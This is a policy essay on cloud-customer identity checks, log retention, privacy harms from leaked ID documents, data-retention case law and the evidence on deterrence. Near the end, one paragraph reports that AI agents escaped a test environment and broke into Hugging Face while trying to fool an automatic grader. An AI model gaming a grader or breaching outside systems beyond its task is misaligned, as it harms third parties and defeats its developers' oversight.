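Rules that make providers verify customers and keep logs create records about every customer, nearly all of whom will never misuse a machine. How much privacy they lose depends on what the records contain. A record of which account held an IP address for twelve minutes reveals little, and European and American courts let investigators obtain it fairly easily. A store of passport scans is much more dangerous because thieves want it, and a store of prompts can reveal what a customer is working on or worried about.

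### What each kind of record exposes

| Record | Whom it exposes | What a thief gets | What a secret government demand could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | Every customer who had to prove who they were | The means to open accounts in the customer's name; often a home address | The person behind an anonymous website |
| Payment records | The customer and whoever pays the bill | Card details; the owner of a cryptocurrency wallet | Who funds a newspaper or a campaign |
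| Connection metadata (addresses and times) | The customer and people they contact | Daily habits and rough locations | Where a customer signed in from, and which services their machines contacted |
| Prompts and outputs | The operator and anyone the text mentions | Passwords, business plans, unpublished work | What a journalist is investigating, and perhaps the sources |
| Contents of an instance | Often people who have never heard of the provider, such as a clinic's patients | Source code, keys, whole databases | Anything on the disk |

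Thieves mostly want documents and card numbers for fraud and don't care whose they are, while a government usually wants to find one person. Suppose a reporter in exile rents a server under a pen name to publish leaked documents. Her home government can't read the disk, but a stolen scan of her passport would identify her and let it pressure her relatives. The government might also get her name through a legal request to the country where the provider is based. US courts can forbid a provider from telling a customer about a demand. A dissident who organises protests from a rented server runs the same risks.

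Payment records can reveal more than a single payment. Anyone can read a Bitcoin wallet's transactions, but they don't include the owner's name. The US draft rule would require providers to record customers' wallet numbers, so a leak could link a customer's name to years of unrelated transactions.

For security researchers, the sensitive data is in their prompts and instances, which may contain details of unfixed software flaws. Their work also resembles an attack, so a provider is more likely to ask them for documents and examine their accounts closely.

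Some people would lose access to the service. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, and a refugee with an expired passport may also fail an identity check. The US draft allows providers to verify customers without documents, but a company facing a $250,000 fine for a mistake might find it easier to refuse customers who have none.

Many comments on the US draft raised privacy concerns. In *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), the Consumer Choice Center, a consumer advocacy group, argued that the checks would also threaten free speech online. ITIF warned that customers would have to send sensitive information in insecure forms, such as scans of paper documents, and that hackers might target the providers that stored it. The US Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents businesses,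 wanted a "risk-based, privacy-conscious approach" instead. Allison and Triolo thought the rules could give European privacy activists another reason to challenge data transfers to the US.

The International Center for Law & Economics took the other side in comments on the department's earlier request for views. It argued that the government may have to step in because providers may not bear the harm that anonymous accounts cause the public. That is a good argument for some kind of check, but it also applies to storing identity documents, because when a provider loses a million passport scans, most of the harm falls on other people.

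### Identity documents do leak

On 31 August 2026, a source told the journalist Brian Krebs about Nexus, a criminal service that claimed to sell scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian driver's licences. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) found that a blank search returned about 11.5 million pages of some 15 results each, or roughly 172 million records of all kinds. Krebs also searched for friends and relatives, with their permission. He found licences for nine of them, and all nine confirmed that they had been travelling on or close to the date stamped on their scans.

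The evidence pointed to IDScan.net, a company that checks identity documents for car rental firms, shops and cannabis dispensaries. IDScan.net's *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) confirms that an intruder had access to part of its cloud systems from 4 April to 2 September. The notice doesn't mention Nexus or give the number of people affected. It reports no known misuse, which is hard to reconcile with the sale of the scans if they came from IDScan.net.

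Krebs' scan dated from June 2025, about ten months before the company says the intrusion began. If Nexus got the scan in that intrusion, somebody had kept the images long after the clerk needed them. A security researcher told Krebs that such a leak is especially dangerous for people fleeing domestic violence or living under witness protection, because they can't easily change their faces even if they change their names.

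Other leaks are smaller but show how many kinds of company hold these documents:

- Security Affairs' *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* reports a count in which 37 of the 88 breaches happened between January 2024 and August 2026. In one, a support contractor for the chat service Discord exposed about 70,000 government IDs. They belonged to users who had appealed against a decision about their age.
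- A private website that handled British visa applications left more than 100,000 passport scans and selfies open to anyone, according to City AM's *Visa data leak piles pressure on Britain’s digital ID push*.
- A researcher found about 985,000 photo IDs online in June 2026, as a reader recounts under Schneier on Security's *One Million Passports Leaked Online* (2026).
- 404 Media's *ID Verification Service for TikTok, Uber, X Exposed Driver Licenses* describes a specialist identity-checking firm, AU10TIX, that left administrators' passwords online for more than a year.

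None of these companies was checking cloud customers, and the risk at a typical company can't be estimated from a count of breaches without knowing how many companies had none. But hiring a specialist clearly doesn't remove the risk, and it may concentrate it, since one specialist holds documents for many clients. A small provider might still have little choice but to hire one. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) describes most of the coalition's members as small or medium-sized.

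The size of a leak also depends on how long providers must keep files. Suppose a provider opens 100,000 foreign accounts a year and each stays open for a year. If it keeps each file for two years after the account closes, as the US draft would require, it holds about 300,000 files. If it keeps them for five years, as India requires, it holds about 600,000. The US draft allows providers to keep only a written description of each passport. A provider that did this and deleted each scan right after the check would have very few scans to lose, though names, addresses and document numbers could still leak.

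### Does record-keeping change lawful behaviour?

People may avoid lawful activities if they think somebody is recording them. The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US internet surveillance. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and al-Qaeda, over 32 months. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30% after the revelations, depending on the calculation, and articles on less sensitive subjects didn't show a similar drop.

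Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, compared Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries before and after the same date. They had people rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the government. US searches for the terms with high ratings fell by about 2%.

These studies can't exclude other causes, such as fading interest in terrorism news, and their estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. They also measured a reaction to sudden publicity about spying, while a cloud customer who uploads a passport may soon forget about it.

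In 2008, when Germany had just begun requiring companies to keep everyone's phone and internet connection records for six months, the polling firm Forsa surveyed about 1,000 people about the law. Half said they would avoid contacting a psychotherapist, marriage counsellor or drug adviser by phone or email because of it, and one in thirteen said they had already avoided phone or email at least once. Critics of the law commissioned the survey, and people don't always do what they tell pollsters they would.

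Together, the studies make it likely that some people would give up lawful activity, especially on sensitive subjects. They don't estimate how large this effect would be among people who rent computers. The effect seems most likely to be large for prompts, since typing a medical worry into a chatbot is much more like a search than renting a sandbox is.

### Naming a customer or mapping a life

If an investigator asks who held 203.0.113.7 at 06:06:30, the answer adds only a name, because the victim's log already shows what that address did. If the investigator instead asks for a year of the freelancer's connection records, the answer could include sign-ins from home, hotels and clients' offices, along with every website the freelancer's agents opened. European courts in particular have based their rules on this difference.

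In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU Court of Justice struck down a 2006 directive that required telephone and internet companies to keep everybody's traffic and location data for between six months and two years. In 2016 it held that national laws could not impose such general retention to fight crime either, and that a court or independent body should normally approve access to the data beforehand. In 2020 it made exceptions that let governments require companies to keep customers' names to fight any crime, and the IP addresses of users' connections to fight serious crime.

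The Court went further in a 2024 case about Hadopi, a French agency that pursued people who shared films and music illegally. Copyright owners collected IP addresses from file-sharing networks, and the agency asked internet companies whose they were. It had no judge's approval and handled too many cases to seek it each time. The ruling, Court of Justice of the European Union's *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), allows governments to require general retention of IP addresses to fight crime of any kind, on conditions:

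1. Companies must keep names, IP addresses and other traffic or location data in separate stores, with a "genuinely watertight separation" between them, and for no longer than strictly necessary.
2. Officials may use the address only to identify its holder, not to follow what that person does online.
3. A court or independent body must approve any step that could reveal details of someone's private life. In the French system, this meant linking a repeat offender's name to the titles of the works they had shared. The review can't be fully automatic.
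4. An independent body must regularly check the agency's system.

The judges reasoned that an IP address may be the only lead to someone who commits a crime online, and that refusing access would risk "systemic impunity", according to eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases*. La Quadrature du Net, one of the groups that brought the case, objects in *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) that officials can now identify people "for petty purposes" without asking a judge. That fairly describes the result for a single address. The protection against profiling depends on companies keeping the data stores separate, which customers can't check.

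The minimum record for a deleted instance could meet these conditions if the provider stored the address lease separately from the customer's name and from the image and job numbers. A query would then link one lease to one name. However, the 2024 ruling concerned internet access companies. In 2020 the Court had rejected general retention of personal data by hosting companies, so a law requiring cloud providers to keep every lease might still face a challenge.

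EU rules on data retention may change again. In September 2026, Advocate General Szpunar, who gives the Court of Justice non-binding advice, proposed letting governments require general retention of all traffic and location data if companies keep the categories strictly apart. But he found that a Belgian law failed this test because it didn't require that separation and let companies decide some of what to keep and for how long (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Retention of electronic communications data*, 2026).

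The European Commission has also been considering an EU-wide retention law. It had planned to finish assessing the law's likely effects in early 2026, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that the results were still unpublished.

### The American line

US law starts from the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979. In *Carpenter* (2018), it refused to extend the doctrine to a week of location records from a mobile phone company. Such records can reveal visits to homes and doctors' offices, and people can hardly avoid creating them, so police generally need a warrant to obtain them.

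Lower courts have not extended this protection to ordinary IP address records. One appeals court held that recording which IP addresses a person contacts is like recording dialled numbers, partly because the user has to choose to visit a site (Arnold & Porter's *Still "Penned" In* (2021)). Another applied the third-party doctrine to an internet company's record of a customer's home address (FEDagent's *Fifth Circuit*). A US investigator can therefore usually trace an IP address lease to a name without a warrant, although the Stored Communications Act requires at least a subpoena.

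In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, the public defenders Valladares and Rajan (2026) asked the Supreme Court to change this. Police investigating the sexual exploitation of a child had obtained 23 days of IP addresses for a TikTok account. One address belonged to an internet customer in Nevada, and police got the customer's name with an administrative subpoena, which doesn't require a judge's approval. The defenders argue that 23 days of addresses can map a person's movements as phone records do. The case is a weak example, because most of the addresses pointed to South Korea but the man police arrested was in Nevada. The justices asked the government to respond by 10 September 2026, according to the docket for *James Patrick Burns, Petitioner v. United States* (US Supreme Court, 2026).

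Their argument is stronger for the sign-in records that the US draft would make cloud providers keep for years. If someone signed in several times a day, these records would show roughly where they had been. Address lease records, which the draft leaves out, would be more useful to investigators and reveal less about the customer.

In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), five of the nine US Supreme Court justices extended *Carpenter* to Google's Location History, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres. A sixth justice reached the same result for different reasons. Police had asked Google for records of every phone near a robbed bank. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to matter and that users had chosen to turn the feature on. The majority rejected both arguments and compared the records to emails, photographs and calendars,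 which users reasonably regard as their own even though a company stores them.

Prompts are a good fit for that comparison, so courts may well protect them too. But the justices didn't rule on prompts, and, as Fallon notes, Pennsylvania's highest court has held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches. A search history is probably the closest analogy to a chatbot's log.

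### Checks that reveal less

An escrow system can protect customers by keeping their names from the cloud provider. A customer proves their identity to a separate registrar, which gives the provider only a random number. If a court orders it, the provider hands over the number and the registrar looks up the name. A thief who breaks into the provider finds no passports, but the registrar becomes a very attractive target. Government bodies are vulnerable too. In April 2026 an attack on the French agency that handles passports and identity cards may have exposed names, birth dates and addresses, according to ThaiCERT's *France’s ANTS Identity Document System Hit by Cyberattack, Personal Data Potentially Exposed* (2026).

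The registrar can encrypt each name and split the key among three organisations so that any two can open it together. Suppose each has a 2% chance of losing its part to a thief in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least two parts leak is

$$3 \times 0.02^2 \times 0.98 + 0.02^3 \approx 0.0012$$

That is about 0.12%, compared with 2% for one organisation holding the whole key. The benefit mostly disappears if all three run the same faulty software. Customers must also trust the courts that can open the escrow, and the exiled reporter would want to know whether her own government's courts were among them. Escrow doesn't help when an account is hijacked, because the name in escrow is the victim's.

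Cryptography can also let a customer prove one fact, such as being a verified resident of the EU, without giving a name. The customer's phone holds a secret number *s*, which a government office has certified without learning it. For each provider, the phone calculates a pseudonym

$$p = H(s, \text{provider})$$

where *H* is a hash function. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the office certified the number without revealing it. A suspended customer who returns to the same provider gets the same pseudonym, so the provider can keep them out. A second provider sees an unrelated pseudonym and can't compare notes with the first.

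By the end of 2026, EU countries have to offer digital identity wallets that can disclose selected facts. A credential without a name confirms that a real person opened the account, but an investigator can't learn from it whom to contact. For attribution, a provider would have to combine it with escrow. Everyone also has to trust the office that issues credentials, people can sell or lend theirs, and somebody without accepted papers still can't get one.

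Checking only risky accounts keeps most customers' documents out of the system without any new technology. With the classifier in the earlier example, a provider with a million accounts would ask only about 10,000 customers for a passport, but would miss ten of the 100 malicious accounts. Customers have to trust the provider's judgement of what looks suspicious, and security researchers would probably hand over documents more often than anyone else. The Discord leak also shows that the documents people submit when they appeal need the same protection.

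Short retention limits what a thief or an official can get from a log. A provider that keeps connection records for 30 days exposes about a twelfth as much at any moment as one that keeps them for a year. Investigators can work with short retention only if victims notice the harm quickly and police can have the relevant records preserved before they are deleted. Preservation needs limits too, because US authorities can order it without a judge's approval, so they could preserve many accounts' records and look for grounds to read them later.

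A company can also run the search itself and release only the likely matches, as in the marker searches that Chocron and colleagues propose. The Google case is a useful test of this approach because it was also a "reverse" search. In a reverse search, police start with facts about a crime and look for a person, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* explains. Google first gave police location data for 19 devices, without names. Police were then supposed to choose the relevant devices for a longer search, and finally ask for the names of a few.

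Justice Jackson, in a separate opinion in *Chatrie*, pointed out that police asked for the extra data and the names for all 19 devices, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. They settled on nine, and the data for three of those showed trips to places such as homes, a school and a hospital. Police got three names. The warrant had set no criteria for choosing among the devices, so the privacy of the other users depended on Google's willingness to argue. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) notes that the justices left other important questions to lower courts, including whether this warrant was valid. A marker search would be safer if a judge approved the markers, the time window and the minimum number of matches beforehand, and then gave separate approval before the vendor released any name.

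In July 2025 Google moved Location History onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer warrants for these searches. Model vendors could similarly leave prompts with their customers, as Anthropic is starting to do for some businesses. This is probably the best protection available for an honest company, but a malicious operator would control the only copy of the evidence.

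## Do traceability and penalties deter misuse?

Rules that make operators easier to identify probably deter firms and casual offenders, who have something to lose and operate where they can be taken to court. They are much less likely to deter a determined attacker in a country that won't extradite suspects. Nobody seems to have measured how such rules affect cloud customers, so the evidence comes from similar measures against money laundering, anonymous phones, ordinary crime and websites that sell cyberattacks.

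### The expected penalty

In the simplest model of deterrence, an offender compares the gain from an attack with the expected penalty:

$$\text{expected penalty} = p_{\text{id}} \times p_{\text{reach}} \times L$$

Here *p*<sub>id</sub> is the chance that investigators identify the offender, *p*<sub>reach</sub> is the chance that a court or the police can then act against that person, and *L* is the resulting loss to the offender, including fines, damages and the value the offender puts on avoiding time in prison.

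Suppose, with invented figures, that better records raise the chance of identifying an offender from 5% to 20%, and that the loss is $1 million. Suppose also that the authorities can reach an offender abroad 10% of the time, and a firm with offices and a bank account 90% of the time.

| | Expected penalty at 5% identification | Expected penalty at 20% identification |
|---|---|---|
| Remote offender, reachable 10% of the time | $5,000 | $20,000 |
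| Firm, reachable 90% of the time | $45,000 | $180,000 |

If misuse would bring the firm or the remote offender $100,000, the better records change only the firm's choice. The firm stops once its chance of identification passes about 11%. For the remote offender, even certain identification would only make the expected penalty equal to the gain. Extradition would do more to deter the remote offender, because if the authorities could reach the offender half the time, a 20% chance of identification would cancel the gain.

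An agent also lets one person repeat an attack with little extra effort. If each attack carries an independent 5% chance of identification, the chance of being identified at least once over 20 attacks is 64%. But a country that refuses to extradite someone for one attack will probably refuse for twenty, so the expected penalty is only about $64,000, against a gain of $2 million.

Misidentification weakens deterrence too. Suppose the firm has a 5% chance of being punished for somebody else's attack however well it behaves, perhaps because an intruder used its account. Misuse then raises its chance of punishment from 5% to 20%, so good behaviour saves it $135,000 instead of $180,000.

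### Does the evidence on certainty apply to remote attackers?

In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin reviews the research and concludes that the certainty of arrest deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Real offenders therefore don't seem to follow the formula, in which doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the loss.

One study he finds convincing looked for a fall in offending in Florida at age 18, when much harsher adult penalties begin, and found almost none. Another found that longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no effect in Richmond, Virginia. California's "three strikes" law cut arrests by about 20% among people facing a third strike, but only by threatening them with 25 years or more in prison. By contrast, the threat of a near-certain but short stay in jail strongly motivated people to pay overdue fines.

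One explanation is that an arrest itself can make someone lose a job or the respect of friends and family. Tyler (2024) ranks the speed of punishment below its likelihood and above its severity. Nagin is less sure about speed, since some people would rather get a prison term over with.

This research supports identity checks and logging less than it first appears to, because the evidence is about arrest. An attacker whom investigators identify but never arrest may lose little beyond the chance to travel.

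Nagin also distinguishes between police as "sentinels", whose presence discourages crime, and police as "apprehension agents", who catch offenders afterwards. He thinks most of the deterrence comes from sentinels. In one experiment, doubling patrols at high-crime addresses reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%. The evidence that catching offenders deters others is limited, and he doubts that better investigations raise the risk of arrest much. Cloud records mostly help with investigations after misuse has happened.

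There is also some evidence that visible police deter some crimes more than others. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, while crimes such as fraud changed less. Hacking from a rented server is more like fraud than robbery in this respect.

### Shell companies and banks

An identity check can't deter anyone if the provider skips it. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a direct test of whether businesses carry out such checks. Researchers posed as consultants and emailed firms that set up companies for a fee. They requested a shell company, meaning one with no real business, and asked which identity documents they would have to send. International standards require that the authorities be able to trace such a company to its real owner.

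| Outcome | 2010–11, 7,146 approaches | 2020–21, about 5,400 approaches |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Offer that required certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Offer that required an uncertified copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offer with no identification at all | 8.7% | 10% |

A customer who wanted an untraceable company had to approach about 11 firms on average in the first round and about 10 in the second. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so the small decline may not reflect a real change. Many governments tightened their rules between the rounds, but the results show no sign that untraceable companies became harder to get.

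The checks were weakest in some of the countries that promote them. In the first round, a customer had to approach more than 25 firms in offshore financial centres to find one that would set up a company without identification, but only about ten in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Over 40% of the US firms that replied were willing to do so. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues) found the same pattern among 1,639 firms, and firms in tax havens also responded more to a mention of international law. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) found that firms complied less often when the customer offered to pay a premium.

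The second round included a separate test of banks, which have stronger reasons to be careful. Findley and colleagues report that banks, like company-formation firms, took remarkably little notice of how risky a customer looked. The figures are harder to use because the paper combines the bank results with the others and gives the share of approaches that succeeded without identification as 4% in one place and 7.3% in another. It also quotes David Lewis, then executive secretary of the body that sets the international standards, who said in 2019 that the preventive measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate".

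None of this measures whether the checks reduce crime. Money laundering is secret, so nobody knows how much of it there would be without the checks. Some criminals may have given up after a refusal, or never tried.

The comparison fits small cloud resellers quite well, since they also sell a cheap product online to strangers and lose money when they turn customers away. It fits the largest cloud providers less well, because they can automate their checks and a regulator can watch a handful of companies closely. But an operator needs only one seller that skips the check. If 10% of sellers do, an operator who tries 22 has a 90% chance of finding one, and an agent could send those requests in minutes.

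### SIM-card registration

Many governments require people to show identification before using a prepaid SIM card. Like a cloud account, a SIM card is cheap and easy to resell or steal, and an offender may need it only briefly.

Mexico introduced mandatory SIM registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later, after an assessment found that it had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it was meant for, according to a phone industry report quoted in Statewatch's *UK history repeats itself with calls to introduce mandatory SIM registration*. *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016), by the industry's trade body, GSMA, found no empirical evidence up to then that registration directly reduces crime. Phone companies have to do the registering, which gives them a reason to doubt its value, and a lack of evidence does not show that registration has no effect.

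The strongest figure in favour of SIM registration comes from the Philippines. Manila Bulletin's *SIM card registration works* reports that police credited registration with a 42.9% fall in cybercrime. This is a before-and-after comparison by an organisation with a stake in the result. Without a similar country or region that had no registration, we can't tell how much of the fall came from other police work or from changes in what victims reported. Evidence from Nigeria is more modest. Biometric Update's *Nigeria struggles to utilize biometric SIM registration to ID criminals* mentions three kidnapping investigations in which the police used the database successfully.

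Mexico is again trying to link mobile phone lines to named people, and its phone companies had linked 107.8 million by 5 December 2026, according to Periódico Correo's *México vincula 107 millones de líneas móviles al registro obligatorio de celulares* (2026). President Claudia Sheinbaum defends the registry as a measure against extortion (Vanguardia's *Sheinbaum defiende el registro de líneas de teléfono celular*, 2026), but the number of registered lines doesn't show whether extortion has fallen.

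The burden on ordinary users is easier to see. In August, about 2.5 million Mexicans had not linked their numbers, some customers reported faults in the companies' systems, and the regulator expected to switch about 2.6 million lines back on within days (El Financiero's *¿'Rebelión' en el registro de líneas móviles?* (2026)). In Niger, losing a line in a similar campaign made a household about 33 percentage points less likely to run a non-farm business, according to *Mobile infrastructure and rural business enterprises* (Annan and Sanoh, 2017). A cloud customer who fails an identity check can usually find another provider more easily than a villager can find another phone network.

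Criminals can respond to phone registration by using other people's identities. R3D, a Mexican digital-rights group, predicted more phone theft, impersonation and black-market SIM cards in El Punto Crítico's *Alertan que registro telefónico con CURP elevaría robo de identidad* (2026). Registration in Pakistan led to a black market and more identity fraud, according to Privacy International's *101*. Cloud providers face a similar risk, because stricter sign-up checks would make stolen accounts more valuable, and attackers who switched to them would harm more lawful customers.

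### Did German data retention solve crimes?

In March 2010, Germany's constitutional court struck down a 2008 law that required retaining everyone's connection records. A 2011 Max Planck Institute study (English translation, 2022) compared clearance rates (the share of recorded crimes that police solve) from 1987 to 2010. It found no sign that retention had raised these rates, even for computer crime, or that ending it had lowered them. Switzerland had kept such records for about ten years, and its police did not solve a systematically higher share of crimes than Germany's.

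The study is weak evidence about hacking, and the institute itself gives most of the reasons. Police asked for connection records in only a tiny share of cases, so even a large benefit in those cases would hardly change a national average. While the law was in force, a temporary court order also blocked nearly all access to the retained data in computer-crime cases, so comparing those years with the years before and after couldn't show what full access would have achieved.

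Investigators the institute interviewed thought the loss of records mattered a good deal in internet crime cases. They said an IP address was often their only lead, companies quickly deleted the matching customer records, and many cases stayed unsolved. One investigator compared the internet to road traffic without licence plates. They might overstate the value of a tool they wanted back, but their account matches what happens when a provider deletes an address lease before anybody asks for it.

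A later study, *Crime Prevention Effects of Data Retention Policies* (Maennig and Wilhelm, 2023), suggests that retention may prevent crimes without helping police solve many more of them. It used records from 147 regions in 12 European countries, which introduced and cancelled retention at different times. The study estimates that two years after a law took effect, property crime was about 8% lower than it would otherwise have been. After countries cancelled their laws, property crime rose by a similar amount. Clearance rates improved only slightly, so in the University of Hamburg's *The Impact of Data Retention on Crime* (2026), Maennig attributes most of the fall to fear of getting caught and adds that the effect may fade as offenders adapt.

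I am cautious about this result. A more common statistical method showed small increases in crime in the same data. Maennig and Wilhelm have good reason to reject that method, because it can get even the direction of an effect wrong when laws start at different times. But they calculate their margins of error as if the regions were separate cases. Only 12 governments made the decisions, so the estimates are probably less precise than they look. It is also not obvious why phone records would deter so much theft and burglary.

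Maennig and Wilhelm could not study cybercrime because too few countries had published figures on it. The offenders who gave up theft presumably lived near their victims, where police could arrest them. Even if the estimate is right, it supports the prediction for people police can arrest and provides little evidence about an attacker on another continent.

### Police action against attack services

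The closest comparison is with "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and buyers need almost no skill. Many are teenagers who want to disrupt an online game or a school exam.

In December 2022 the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized the web addresses of the 48 largest booters, about half of those in operation. Police seized another 13 addresses in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects using records of millions of attacks, visits to the seized sites and messages on hacking forums.

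After the first seizures, attacks fell by roughly 20% to 40% worldwide, mainly among the types that booters usually sell. One set of sensors recorded a drop from about 45,000 attacks a week to 25,000. The effect lasted six weeks at most. Police action may not explain all of the drop, because attacks often fall around Christmas.

More than half of the seized booters returned, typically within a day, by setting up new web addresses. Visits to them stayed 80% to 90% below the earlier level, but attacks recovered, so customers had probably found other services or methods. All the booters seized in May 2023 came back, and those seizures had no clear effect on the number of attacks. Seizures in 2018 had much the same result. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) reports that one service had a spare address ready, and that three days later this address was among the world's million most popular sites.

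Warning advertisements were cheaper and may have worked better. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed level for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the difference disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. Much like Nagin's sentinels, the advertisements reached people who were about to commit a crime.

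The police also seem to have changed some minds. Vu and colleagues found that forum users now rarely claimed that booters were legal, and more of them expected arrests. At least two booter operators openly gave up and tried to sell their code or find other work. *Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025) argues that it would be a success if booters became niche services for committed criminals instead of casual tools for teenagers.

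Deterring casual users also seems a sensible goal for ready-made hacking agents, which may attract the same sort of customer as booters, the websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. Cloud providers could warn a customer whose new account starts scanning strangers' servers. But the booter seizures mainly tested whether removing a seller reduces crime, and only partly whether customers fear being identified. Police also can't seize an ordinary cloud provider as they would a booter, because nearly all its customers use it lawfully.

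### Benefits that don't depend on deterrence

Records can be worth keeping even if they deter nobody. A provider that can link a hundred sandboxes to one account can close the account and stop an attack under way, wherever the attacker lives and without knowing their real name. This is probably the largest benefit of keeping records when the attacker is remote, although the provider has to act within hours.

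Victims can also use records to claim compensation, but they can collect it only if the defendant can pay. If a remote attacker has no assets that a court can reach, a victim who has the attacker's verified name could win a judgment but not enforce it.

Finally, better records can persuade law-abiding firms to take more care. Suppose monitoring costs a firm $20,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $1 million accident from 20% to 5%. It saves society $150,000 on average. The firm itself saves only the damages it would have had to pay:

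| Chance that the victim identifies the firm | Firm's expected saving, if reachable 90% of the time | Does monitoring pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6,750 | No |
| 20% | $27,000 | Yes |
| 50% | $67,500 | Yes |

Many careless operators use their own names and payment cards, so victims may already identify them more than 20% of the time. If so, new records would change little. Firms hidden behind resellers or shared addresses are the most likely to respond, if liability rules make them pay once someone identifies them.

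An agent that acts outside its task doesn't respond to these incentives as a person would, because it has no money or freedom to lose. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to fool an automatic grader, and a longer prison sentence for hacking would have given them no reason to stop. The threat of a penalty has to influence the developer earlier, when it decides how to isolate a test and whether to restart one after an escape. A large developer is easy to penalize once identified, so its expected penalty depends mostly on whether anybody connects the agents to it. In July 2026, making that connection took luck and a company willing to come forward.

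### Comparing the options

Identity checks can cover every customer (broad KYC) or only those who behave suspiciously (targeted KYC). Under fast preservation, a provider does no identity checks in advance and freezes an account's existing records within hours of a request. The last row of the table uses the earlier example of a provider with a million accounts, 100 of them malicious, and assumes 500 preservation requests a year.

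| | Broad KYC | Targeted KYC | Fast preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it is most likely to deter | Casual offenders and firms within reach | Offenders who need to keep one account for a long time | Firms and offenders who used real names or cards |
| Who moves elsewhere | Attackers, to lax providers or stolen accounts; some customers who want privacy | Attackers whom the provider flags | Attackers who look for providers with short-lived logs |
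| Lawful customers affected | 999,900 | About 10,000 | Fewer than 500 |

Broad KYC burdens about 10,000 lawful customers for each malicious account it covers. Targeted KYC burdens about 111 if its classifier catches 90 of the 100 malicious accounts. At 20 minutes a check, broad KYC takes 333,000 hours of work and targeted KYC takes about 3,400. Broad KYC also adds the privacy risk of storing so many documents. However, if a flagged attacker abandons the account, only broad KYC will have already collected a name, which may be false.

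Fast preservation affects the fewest people, which is why the German Working Group on Data Retention, a campaign group, wants it to replace general retention in the EU. On its own, it probably also deters the least. It can keep a record from expiring, but it can't correct a false name on an account. It also speeds up only the first step of a case, which may not matter to an offender who expects a trial to be years away.

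Displacement matters more when moving is easy. Nagin reports that extra patrols in high-crime places generally did not push crime into nearby streets, and sometimes reduced it there too. But a burglar has to travel and learn a new area, while an operator can point the same script at another provider. The booters returned within days for much the same reason. Strict rules in one country would therefore mostly deter people with a reason to stay with its providers, such as a firm whose data and staff are already there.
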